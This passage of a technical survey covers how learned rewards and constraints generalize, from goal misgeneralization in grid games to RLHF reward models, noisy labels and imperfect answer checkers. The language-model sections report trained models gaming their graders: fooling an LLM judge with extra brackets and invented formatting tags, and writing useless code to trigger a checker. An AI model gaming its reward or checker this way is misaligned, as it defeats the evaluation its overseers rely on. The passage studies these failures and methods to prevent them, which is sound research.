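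- In *Keys and Chests*, only opening chests earns a reward. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and it is a waste of time.

With plain domain randomization, agents did well in distinguishing levels only once these made up about 10% of training levels in *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests*, but about 1% was enough in *Cheese on a Dish*. The lower share is surprising because the researchers had encoded the dish six times in the observations to make agents more likely to follow it than the cheese. Training much longer in that game lowered the threshold only slightly. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, the smallest positive share Langosco and colleagues tried, these results suggest that the necessary share depends heavily on the task.

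Rare exceptions are an even greater problem when a learner fits an objective to a few demonstrations. If the rug is away from the window in 1% of rooms, the chance that thirty recordings include at least one such room is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If it is away from the window in 10% of rooms, the chance rises to 96%, although most sets of thirty recordings would include only a few such rooms.

### Choosing levels by regret

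Instead of waiting for distinguishing levels to turn up, a training method can look for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy achieves there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

In the ideal version, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels that maximizes the agent's average regret, and the agent tries to minimize that regret. An agent that goes to the corner regardless of where the cheese is has no regret when the cheese is there, so the adversary moves the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to follow it.

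The guarantee has a two-step proof. The agent can observe the level, so some policy is optimal, with zero regret, in every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has an average regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the one it encounters after training. The bound does not depend on the share α.

An adversary that chose levels with a low return would be less useful than one that maximizes regret. It could keep choosing a maze where walls surround the cheese, which would teach the agent nothing because every policy earns zero return there. Regret in that maze is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it.

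Practical methods only approximate the adversary. PLR⊥, one of the methods in the study, draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and trains on those with the highest estimates. ACCEL, another, also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps. In *Cheese in the Corner*, every regret-based method was robust with 1% distinguishing levels, whereas plain randomization needed 10%. When given the exact best return for each level, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

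The exact best return is rarely available, and estimates of it can be badly wrong. The usual estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. In distinguishing levels of *Keys and Chests*, an agent seldom reaches a high return by chance because there are few chests. The estimated regret is then too low, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than plain randomization. All of these methods also assume a reward that remains correct in unusual levels. A learner that is still inferring its reward lacks such a reward, so it needs new demonstrations in those levels.

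### A reward that survives a change of environment

A learned reward can fail in a new environment even if it perfectly explained the expert's behavior in the old one. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced AIRL. They learned a reward in one environment, changed the environment, and trained a new policy on the old reward. The new policy can train as long as it needs in the changed environment, so a low score points to a problem with the reward.

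In one test, an agent had to pass a wall on the left to reach its goal, and the researchers then moved the opening to the right. The reward from AIRL worked in this maze only if it depended on the state alone. Rewards that also depended on the action had encoded the expert's route, which was now blocked. In another test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, the damaged ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130. A new policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and a policy that GAIL had copied from the healthy ant's expert scored −59.

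Fu and colleagues used one training environment in each case, so the success came from restricting the form of the reward, not from varying the environment. The restriction is a deliberate regularizer, and it lowered the score when nothing changed between training and testing. The half-cheetah earned 892 with it and 1,840 without it. As in the grid world of Gaurav and colleagues, the better objective didn't produce the better score in the original environment.

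Fu and colleagues call rewards that work under any dynamics *disentangled*. Such rewards have remained difficult to learn from one environment. *OPIRL* (2021) repeated this kind of transfer test with a new method and reports that the other IRL methods did not reach near-optimal behaviour when the structure of the environment changed. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the training environment, but such a test cannot distinguish overfitting from shaping that depends on the old dynamics.

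### One reward for several environments

Training on several environments attacks the problem from the other side. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended AIRL so that it fits one reward to demonstrations from many environments. For environment i, the learned function inside the discriminator is

f_i(s, s′) = g(s) + γ h_i(s′) − h_i(s)

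All environments share the reward g, and each has its own shaping term h_i. Anything that helps explain the expert's behaviour in only one environment can go into that environment's h_i, but g has to fit the behaviour in all of them.

They compared three ways of collecting 50 demonstrations: all in one environment, in several random ones, or in several that the learner chose because the current reward seemed likely to do worst there. Some environments added walls to a maze, and others changed a simulated robot's body or gravity. They then trained new policies on each learned reward in ten environments where no expert had given demonstrations. On the scale below, 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert, and the ± values are standard errors.

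| Task | One environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 ± 7 | 53 ± 12 | 71 ± 2 |
| Hopper | 34 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 52 ± 4 |
| Half-cheetah | 16 ± 7 | 40 ± 11 | 35 ± 13 |
| Swimmer | 44 ± 8 | 53 ± 5 | 69 ± 12 |

Random variation raised the average score in all four tasks, but only the hopper's improvement is clearly larger than the uncertainty. In the maze and swimmer tasks, chosen environments beat random ones by less than two standard errors, so their advantage may be partly luck. Adding demonstrations in a single maze environment made little difference, which suggests that the learner needed more varied environments rather than more data. Unusually, simple copying beat all three learned rewards in the swimmer task, with a score of 130. The expert's way of swimming apparently still worked well despite the changes in body and gravity.

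The strongest evidence comes from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers generated small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions and controlled how much they differed. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations, either from one environment or spread over a set of ten. The researchers then calculated the best policy for each learned reward in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss. The table gives these losses multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

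| Source of the demonstrations | Ten environments, all about equally different | Ten environments, some similar and some very different |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Each of the ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Chosen for information | 2.86 | 12.63 |

Taking the environments in turn reduced the worst loss by 83% when they were all about equally different from one another. With an uneven set, it reduced the loss by only 20%, because many of the demonstrations came from environments that provided much the same information. Choosing environments for the information they added reduced the loss by 48%.

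In another set, the ten environments differed but all revealed the same information about the reward, and every method performed about equally well. The benefit therefore came from what the variation revealed about the reward rather than from having several environments. Villin and colleagues measure this information by how much the expert's best behaviour would change if the reward changed slightly.

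In these experiments, variation improved the learned reward itself. A new policy was optimized for each test environment, so the improvement can't be explained by an agent merely having practised under varied conditions. But the evidence is clearest in tiny environments, where the learner could calculate everything exactly and knew how the expert chose actions. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

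This benefit differs from the one that slips may provide. The learner in both studies knew which environment each demonstration came from and combined environments with different transition functions. A grid world with a slip probability of 0.1 has only one transition function, so combining environments can't explain why the constraint in Gaurav and colleagues' grid was more accurate at that slip probability. The highway task in the constraint-learning benchmark, with its 3,041 recorded traffic scenarios, comes closer to accidental domain randomization. Learning the constraint from 10, 100 and all 3,041 scenarios, and scoring each version on new traffic, would show whether this variety helps.

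### Experts who look ahead by different amounts

Experts can also behave differently without any change in the environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different discount factors, so some value the future more than others. The learner has to infer these factors together with the reward.

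To score a learned reward, they generated 100 environments with random transitions and discount factors. In each, they calculated the best policy for the learned reward, measured that policy's value under the true reward, and expressed the shortfall as a fraction of the best possible value. With three experts, the average shortfall was at most 4% in five of six combinations of method and task, and 21% in the sixth.

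The same test showed that a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still transfer poorly. In the simplest task, with demonstrations from only two experts, the researchers found a reward that reproduced both experts exactly for each pair of discount factors they tried. About 40% of these rewards had a shortfall above 50% in the new environments.

All training demonstrations in a task came from the same transition function, so the study isn't evidence for domain randomization. Its scoring procedure would suit a noise sweep, though. Researchers could take the reward or constraint learned at each slip probability and test it in the same 100 random environments, with new policies each time. No learned objective would then have the advantage of being tested at the noise level it was learned at.

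### Randomizing the wrong thing

The variety in CoinRun's 100,000 layouts was enough for the agents to learn to jump and dodge in new levels, but it did not correct their goal.

Another maze from Langosco and colleagues shows how easily a designer can miss the feature that matters. The target was a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in every maze so that its position could not mislead the agent, but its colour and shape never varied. When the agent was offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Nothing in training had determined whether the goal was defined by colour or shape, and randomizing the position more thoroughly would not have helped.

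For learned rewards, Villin and colleagues give this problem a mathematical form. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in a new environment is at most

(a term proportional to 1 / number of demonstrations) + (a bias from what no training environment reveals)

More demonstrations reduce the first term, but the bias stays until the designer adds a different kind of environment. For example, if the rug is always blue and the rest of the floor never is, a thousand recordings, each with the rug in a different place, can't show whether the person was avoiding rugs or the colour blue.

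Random variation can also waste demonstrations. Kleine Buening and colleagues placed obstacles at random in a maze, giving each free cell a 30% chance of becoming one. Some of the mazes had no route to a goal, and the researchers write that these yield no information. In a 2026 study, Villin and colleagues found the opposite, since their learner often chose unsolvable mazes. The two results depend on different assumptions about the expert. The expert in the 2026 study moves at random when nothing is worth pursuing, which reveals that all the cells within reach are equally good. A person in a maze without an exit might search methodically or give up, and a learner that expected random movement would draw the wrong conclusion.

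A range that is too wide can make agents overcautious. Suppose the designer of the earlier braking example randomizes the brakes between 1 and 2 m/s². A policy that has no information about their strength has to start braking 8 m from the wall in every episode, although 4 m is enough with the best brakes. Extending the range down to 0.5 m/s² raises this to 16 m, even if such weak brakes almost never occur in reality. A vehicle can avoid most of this extra distance by briefly testing its brakes at the start of each episode, because their strength stays the same until the episode ends.

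An expert who demonstrates in randomized vehicles without knowing the state of the brakes has to be as cautious as one facing noise. The learned forbidden zone therefore grows with the range of brake settings, as it does with noise. If the expert knows the state of the brakes, labelling the recordings with the brake setting would let the learner separate the wall from the stopping distance.

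## Reward models for language models

Chatbot developers also use learned objectives, because nobody can write down a reward function for a helpful answer. But a language model has hardly any environment that could be noisy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition always appends that token. Randomness comes instead from the model sampling its responses, people disagreeing about which response is better, and automatic checkers making mistakes.

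### Comparisons and over-optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has learned to imitate example answers. The model writes two responses to each prompt, and people choose the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model* R, a network that scores responses, by assuming that people prefer response a to response b with probability

σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

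This is the D-REX formula, with human choices in place of rankings by noise level. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

As this training continues, the responses look less and less like the ones people compared. The score keeps rising while human-judged quality stagnates or falls. This is called over-optimization, a form of reward hacking. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse it as, in effect, a coverage problem. If the reward network can't represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the original model's responses generally don't produce the best reward model for the later model's responses.

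Their remedy gives more weight to comparisons between responses the current model is likely to write. If both responses in a pair have become ten times as likely, the pair counts 100 times as much. This requires no new labels, but it can't help with responses that the original model practically never wrote. More varied sampling might help with those, and it would be the closest equivalent to the random actions Freire and colleagues added to the runs they compared.

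### Penalizing steep rewards

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model alone and change how the language model trains on it. They maximize

J(φ) − γ ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the language model's parameters, J(φ) is its average score and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when a tiny change in the parameters would change the average score a lot. To estimate its effect, they calculate the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, and calculate the gradient again. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

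The method penalizes slope deterministically, while training with input noise amounts to a similar penalty. The method leaves the reward model's spikes in place and trains the language model to avoid them, whereas input noise flattens the fitted function itself. A slippery floor has a similar effect to the method when it stops a robot from driving through a narrow gap in its cost map.

The theoretical link to accuracy rests on the assumption that similar responses deserve similar rewards. If two responses are nearly the same but their scores differ widely, the reward model must be wrong about the difference. Suppose the true rewards of such a pair differ by at most d, and call the pair steep if its scores differ by more than K, where K is larger than d. Then

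excess loss ≥ 2 × (σ(K) − σ(d))² × (share of steep pairs)

The excess loss is the amount by which the reward model's prediction error on the current language model's responses exceeds the error that even the true reward would leave. In a steep pair, people would prefer one response at most 62% of the time (for d = 0.5), but the reward model predicts at least 95% (for K = 3). If a tenth of all pairs are steep, the excess loss is at least 0.022, which is small compared with the total loss of 0.69 from guessing.

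The bound works in only one direction, because a reward model without steep pairs can still be wrong. For example, it might overrate a whole class of responses by the same amount. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could even favour such flat but incorrect regions. The argument that flat parameters lead to few steep pairs also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, but a language model picks from a discrete set of words.

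The experiments are more persuasive. In AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the win rates measure agreement with that model rather than with people. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward came either from a rule that checked the answer or from a small language model that saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table shows win rates against reference answers for AlpacaFarm and true accuracy for GSM8K. It gives the size of the trained model in billions of parameters.

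| Training | AlpacaFarm (3B) | GSM8K, rule (1.5B) | GSM8K, judge (1.5B) | GSM8K, judge (0.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% | 20.7% |
| Penalty for leaving the original model | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% | 24.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% | 41.0% |

Without a gradient penalty, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. The penalty largely prevented this, but the 1.5B model still did worse than one trained with a rule-based reward and no penalty, so an accurate reward helped more than good regularization. The penalty also improved results with the rule-based reward. The researchers attribute this to the models focusing less on an easy bonus for correct formatting, though some of the gain may come from better optimization.

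A summarization experiment tested the link between flatness and accuracy more directly, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. During training, the smaller reward model's loss on current responses fell along with the gradient norm. This agrees with the theory, though a correlation within training runs doesn't prove that flatness caused the improvement.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) build on a method that uses random noise to certify a classifier's answers. For each response, they calculate Δ, the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move the response's score across the average for its prompt. They weight the response by 1 − ε/Δ in the policy update, where ε is the size of the errors to guard against. With ε = 0.05, a response with Δ = 0.5 keeps 90% of its weight and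 one with Δ = 0.1 keeps half. The weighting again makes the policy more cautious without correcting the reward model. They report higher win rates than competing methods in most settings.

### Wrong labels

Disagreement between reviewers is the source of randomness that affects the reward model most directly. If every label has the same chance f of being flipped, a response that deserves approval with probability p receives it with probability (1 − 2f)p + f. For f below one half, this shrinks the differences between responses but keeps their order. In practice, however, the flip rate varies between responses, which can change the order. Suppose response A deserves approval with probability 0.9 but is hard to judge, so 40% of its labels are flipped, while B deserves it with probability 0.7 and only 5% are flipped. A then gets approval 58% of the time and B 68%, so even a reward model with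 unlimited data would learn to rank B above A.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, simulated this kind of noise in three data sets of rated responses. They converted the ratings to yes-or-no labels, flipped some of them with probabilities that depended on the response, and tested the reward models on correct labels. Their method estimates a flip rate for each response using a small set of correct labels (5% of the training data), then adjusts the loss. For example, if yes and no labels are each flipped 20% of the time, a recorded yes counts as 1.33 of a yes and −0.33 of a no, so that the loss on average equals the loss with correct labels.

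The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Data set | No correction | Same flip rate for all responses | Flip rate estimated for each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, the uncorrected reward model did worse than always predicting the average. The better reward models also produced safer language models. When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the PKU-SafeRLHF rewards, its safety score on the HarmBench test was 0.665 without correction and 0.794 with it.

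The small set of correct labels explains only part of the improvement, since methods without it also beat uncorrected training on all three data sets. The main results include no reward model trained entirely on correct labels, so they show how much a correction recovers but not how much damage the noise did. Still, they give no sign that wrong labels act as an unplanned regularizer. This agrees with the theory for ordinary curve fitting, where errors in the targets don't flatten the fitted function.

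### Imperfect checkers

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. Such a checker isn't fitted to data, so noise can't improve it, but experiments with faulty checkers show how reward errors affect the policy.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse errors that are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the response is correct. Let J be the share of correct responses that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. In their idealized model, the probability p of a wrong response changes at the rate

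dp/dt = −η (J/s) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and a smaller J mostly slows it down. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is about 0.90. A language model used as a checker on the same test made errors of 16.2% and 33.6%, for a J of about 0.50.

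In practice, random errors often reduce accuracy as well as slow training. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, models trained with J = 0.3 scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker. Gupta and Joshi also describe a Llama model whose training collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Errors that the policy can trigger do more harm than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on arithmetic with a checker whose mistakes they controlled. Moderate random errors delayed training but hardly changed the final result. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write useless code, and accuracy in one run ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When it accepted answers that were close to correct, it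 was approving nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and training stalled. A gradient penalty would probably not steer a model away from near misses, because they form a broad, flat region.

Randomness did help in one case. A trigger that fooled the checker only half the time was not exploited because it no longer earned enough reward. Much the same happened with the flaws in Ha and Schmidhuber's simulated Doom game at higher temperatures.

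Wrong reference answers also fail to produce the rise and fall that some noise sweeps found in constraint learning. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasing shares of wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily, by 1.5 percentage points with 10% wrong answers and 9.8 with 100%. Earlier work had reported smaller losses, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were correct. They also corrected a set of 600 database queries written by people, 62% of which contained errors. Training on the originals gave accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected versions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports results close to those from clean data in most settings with up to 30% wrong answers, which suggests more tolerance of errors but not a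 benefit from them.

### Gains from random rewards

One result seems to contradict the findings above. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from the model or the training algorithm. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping, a limit on how much each update can change the probability of a response. The effects of random rewards cancel out on average without clipping, but clipping can make them reinforce habits from earlier training, which for this model included reasoning in the style of computer code.

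*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) objects that the Qwen model had probably already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Random rewards did little for Llama or made it worse. According to the paper, an unsuitable prompt format also probably made Qwen's starting accuracy look too low, which would exaggerate any gain.

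*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two versions of the OLMo-2 language model produced different results after training on the same responses with the same random rewards, which is further evidence that the outcome depends heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved, but none of the proposed explanations involves a better objective.

Adding noise to a correct reward can also help training without improving the objective. In *ReDit* (2025), small random changes to all-or-nothing rewards made training faster and more stable, which the paper attributes to more varied exploration. Ma and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their results with robots.

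### Agents that use tools

Language models that browse the web or run programs do have an environment, and it can be noisy. Pages change, commands time out and tests sometimes fail for no reason. None of the studies above varied this noise to see whether it regularizes a reward model, and there seems to be no published test of the idea. Gupta and Joshi write that researchers have audited checkers for such agents but have not yet studied the checkers in training.

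The effect would probably differ from that of a slippery floor, because a reviewer or checker often judges an agent by whether it succeeded, so a correct attempt that fails by chance is labeled as bad. If each command fails by chance 2% of the time and one failure ruins the run, a correct solution with 5 commands fails in about 10% of cases, and one with 40 commands fails in about 55%. A reward model fitted to these outcomes would learn to prefer short solutions, even where the longer one is better. To separate this bias from any benefit of wider coverage, researchers could record runs at several failure rates, have reviewers label the quality of the agent's decisions instead of the outcome, and test each reward model on runs without failures.

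## Reading a safety score earned in a noisy environment

A noise sweep in constraint learning usually yields a violation rate and a reward for each noise level. If the violation rate falls, the learned constraint may have become more accurate or too strict, the agent may be overcautious or incompetent, or the noise may have made violations harder to commit. The two numbers are rarely enough to tell these cases apart.

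### Low violation rates without an accurate constraint

The table shows the noise-free results for the robots and the two highway tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Each entry gives the violation rate, then the reward.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0%, 3,478 | 47%, 870 | 40%, 3,025 | 0%, 3,806 |
| Ant | 0%, 7,214 | 0%, 11,956 | 0%, 8,546 | 2%, 13,670 |
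| Walker | 0%, 28 | 0%, 49 | 19%, 127 | 7%, 93 |
| Swimmer | 42%, 578 | 84%, 142 | 88%, 64 | 59%, 191 |
| Pendulum | 100%, 0.9 | 58%, 5.7 | 73%, 1.0 | 39%, 6.6 |
| Highway, speed limit | 14%, −19.1 | 33%, −0.3 | 31%, 1.0 | 24%, −0.9 |
| Highway, distance | 19%, −17.0 | 33%, 3.8 | 41%, 2.2 | 31%, 4.6 |

The walkers without violations hardly move. On the highway, GACL has the fewest violations, but its cars leave the road much more often than the other methods' cars. A car that has left the road probably has less opportunity to speed or tailgate.

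Safer methods do not always earn less reward. In the half-cheetah, swimmer and pendulum tasks, the method with the highest reward also had the lowest violation rate or tied for it. This is partly because the benchmark counts only the reward an agent collects before its first violation.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the learned constraints for four small grid worlds. BC2L, MECL and VICRL mostly learned policies that matched the expert's well, but in most settings the learned constraint ruled out more cells than the true one. MECL and VICRL penalize the number of forbidden cells, but the penalty had little effect. An agent can therefore behave almost perfectly even when its learned constraint is wrong about the cells it has no reason to enter.

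The test can also be too hard for any constraint to pass. Liu and colleagues first tried highway speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but in many of the recorded scenarios the car started above the limit, so every agent broke it. They chose 40 m/s instead.

### Fewer violations than with the true constraint

An agent that receives the true constraint is a useful reference. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learned costs from labels that mark stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe. In their half-cheetah task, which limits the robot's speed, an agent with the true cost earned a reward of 2,787 and broke the limit in 0.42% of time steps. Their own method earned 2,113 and broke it in 0.06%, while an older method based on imitating good runs earned 257 and never broke it. Ranking by violations would put the slowest robot first and the agent with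 the true cost last. Chirra and colleagues treat all violation rates below 1% as equally safe and compare those agents by reward.

They also froze the cost learned with a simple robot and used it to train a different robot, Doggo, from scratch. In a task where Doggo had to stay within boundaries, it broke the true constraint in 0.18% of steps when trained on the learned cost, compared with 0.63% when trained on the true cost. It also earned 26% less reward with the learned cost. No learned cost can be more accurate than the true one, so when an agent commits fewer violations with a learned cost, the cause is a stricter cost, a more cautious policy or luck.

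The labels make this method strict. An evaluator marks a whole segment as unsafe if it contains a single unsafe state, and the classifier then forbids every state that appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the classifier can forbid harmless states but never allows unsafe ones.

The experiments did not vary the noise, but the rule suggests another way that noise could make a cost stricter. Suppose a robot has a 0.5% chance of sliding onto the rug at each step, so that about 39% of its 100-step runs contain a violation. A harmless spot that it passes in every run appears mostly in safe runs and stays permitted. At 1% per step, 63% of runs contain a violation, and the same spot becomes forbidden because it now appears mostly in unsafe runs. A small increase in noise could make the cost forbid most of the floor.

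A shortage of data has a similar effect in methods that are cautious on purpose. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose a confidence level, and their method looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It represents the chance φ that a trajectory is allowed by a Beta distribution, whose parameters act like counts of evidence for and against, and uses a low quantile of this distribution instead of the average. If n recordings support a trajectory and none count against it, the value at 90% confidence is

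φ* = 0.1^(1/(n + 1))

This is 0.46 for two recordings and 0.93 for 29. Subramanian and colleagues therefore expect a very strict constraint and a poor policy from few demonstrations, and a looser constraint as more arrive. The early strictness comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, but a reader who sees only the violation rate could mistake it for success.

### Four cells instead of two

To separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the test conditions, researchers can learn the objective twice from the same demonstrations, once in a noiseless simulator and once in a noisy one. They then freeze both objectives and train new policies on each, with and without noise. This gives four combinations. An ordinary noise sweep covers only two of these, because it tests every agent at the noise level where its objective was learned.

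Suppose the robot has to drive past the rug once. On a dry floor, it exactly follows the edge of the forbidden area in its cost map. On a slippery floor, its position varies with a standard deviation of 2 cm, so it aims to stay 2 cm outside that edge. The violation rates below depend only on where the learned edge lies.

| Learned edge | Dry floor | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm inside the rug | 100% | 69% |
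| Exactly at the rug's edge | 0% | 16% |
| 3 cm outside the rug | 0% | 0.6% |

Suppose the robot learned the first edge on a dry floor. If noise during learning leaves this edge where it was, an ordinary sweep still shows an improvement from 100% to 69%, because the robot drives more carefully. If noise moves the edge to the right place, the figure drops to 16%, and if it moves the edge too far, the figure drops even further. The overly strict constraint in the last row gets the best score in both columns even though it is wrong, so the four cells still need a measure of how much the strictness hinders the robot, such as the length of the detour.

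Comparing the two objectives on the same floor shows how noise changed the objective. Its effect on the policy and the test can be seen by comparing results for the same objective across the two floors. Two reference agents help with this second comparison, one given the true constraint and one that ignores constraints. If the agent that ignores constraints also commits fewer violations on the slippery floor, the noise has made the test easier, as it may have done for the walking robot by making it fall sooner.

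Noise can also make the expert more cautious, so researchers would need to vary the noise in the demonstrations separately. They would fill all four cells twice, once with demonstrations recorded without noise and once with demonstrations recorded with it. With five random seeds, this would require 20 runs to learn the objectives and 40 new policies. Liu and colleagues needed two to four hours per seed for their robots, so the 20 learning runs would take 40 to 80 hours on one machine of the kind they used.

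### What each explanation predicts

The second column below shows how a new policy trained on an objective learned with noise differs, on a dry floor, from one trained on an objective learned without it. The third column shows what happens to this difference if the expert never experienced any noise.

| Explanation | Effect on a dry floor | With noise-free demonstrations | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
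| Smoothing | Fewer violations at little cost in reward | Weaker, or a zone drawn tightly around the demonstrations | The benefit shrinks with more demonstrations |
| Coverage | Fewer violations at little cost in reward | Remains | The error falls mainly in states that only the noisy agents reached |
| Larger backward reachable tube | Longer detours, perhaps fewer violations | Disappears | The forbidden zone grows outwards from the true one |
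| Wrong model of chance | Avoids routes that are harmless when dry | Disappears or changes | A learner based on causal entropy doesn't show it on the same data |
| More cautious policy | None | None | Agents with the true constraint also keep further away under noise |
| Easier test | None | None | Agents that ignore the constraint also commit fewer violations under noise |

Smoothing has a different prediction in the third column because noise on the agent's side alone narrows the objective around the demonstrations.

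Smoothing and coverage look the same on a dry floor, but researchers can tell them apart with the earlier test on held-out demonstrations. The gap in accuracy between training and held-out demonstrations is a better sign of overfitting than accuracy alone, because noise lowers the accuracy of even the best discriminator. A discriminator that is right 84% of the time on both has overfitted less than one that is right 100% of the time on the training demonstrations and 70% on the held-out ones.

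Gaurav and colleagues could test their coverage explanation by calculating the constraint error separately for the cells that only the noisy agents reached. They could also keep the floor dry and start the robot from random places, which should bring most of the same benefit if coverage was the cause.

The constraint error fell in the slippery grid. A larger tube should raise that error, and a cautious policy or an easier test should leave it unchanged, so none of them can explain the drop. In Liu and colleagues' robot experiments, noise lowered only the violation rate, so every explanation in the table is still possible.

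### Measuring a constraint directly

The constraint error is the simplest direct test because it requires no policy, but it counts all mistakes equally. In a 7 × 7 grid, a learner that forbids four harmless cells has the same error as one that allows four forbidden cells (4/49, or about 0.08), although only the second learner's mistakes are dangerous. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) instead reports the false positive rate, which measures how much a method forbids by mistake. If noise makes a constraint stricter, false positives should rise and missed dangers should fall, even if the total error stays the same.

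The error also depends on the budget for the total cost. When Gaurav and colleagues raised this budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 in their grids, the learned constraint assigned high costs to more states. They had expected this, because a larger budget lets an agent visit costly states more often. A comparison between noise levels is therefore valid only if the budget stays fixed.

Outside simulators, nobody knows the true constraint. A partial test is to check whether the learned constraint forbids what the experts did. Gaurav and colleagues fitted constraints to real highway traffic using their own method and two others. All three resulting constraints required a larger gap at higher speeds. At 40 m/s, their method required 125 to 150 m and the other two required 160 to 180 m. The other two also assigned high costs to more of the situations the recorded drivers had been in. Unless those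 drivers were breaking the rule, these constraints are too strict. The test can't detect a constraint that is too loose, because a constraint that allows everything would pass.

### Distances between rewards

Rewards are harder to compare than constraints. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that multiplying a reward by ten changes none of an agent's preferences but makes the squared difference between the original and scaled rewards very large. A tiny reward and its negative have almost identical values but lead to opposite behaviour. Potential shaping can also change a reward a lot without changing which policy is best.

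Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove these irrelevant differences before comparing. Their distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Shaping that adds to the reward for leaving a state adds just as much to the average that the formula subtracts, so it cancels out. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

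D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

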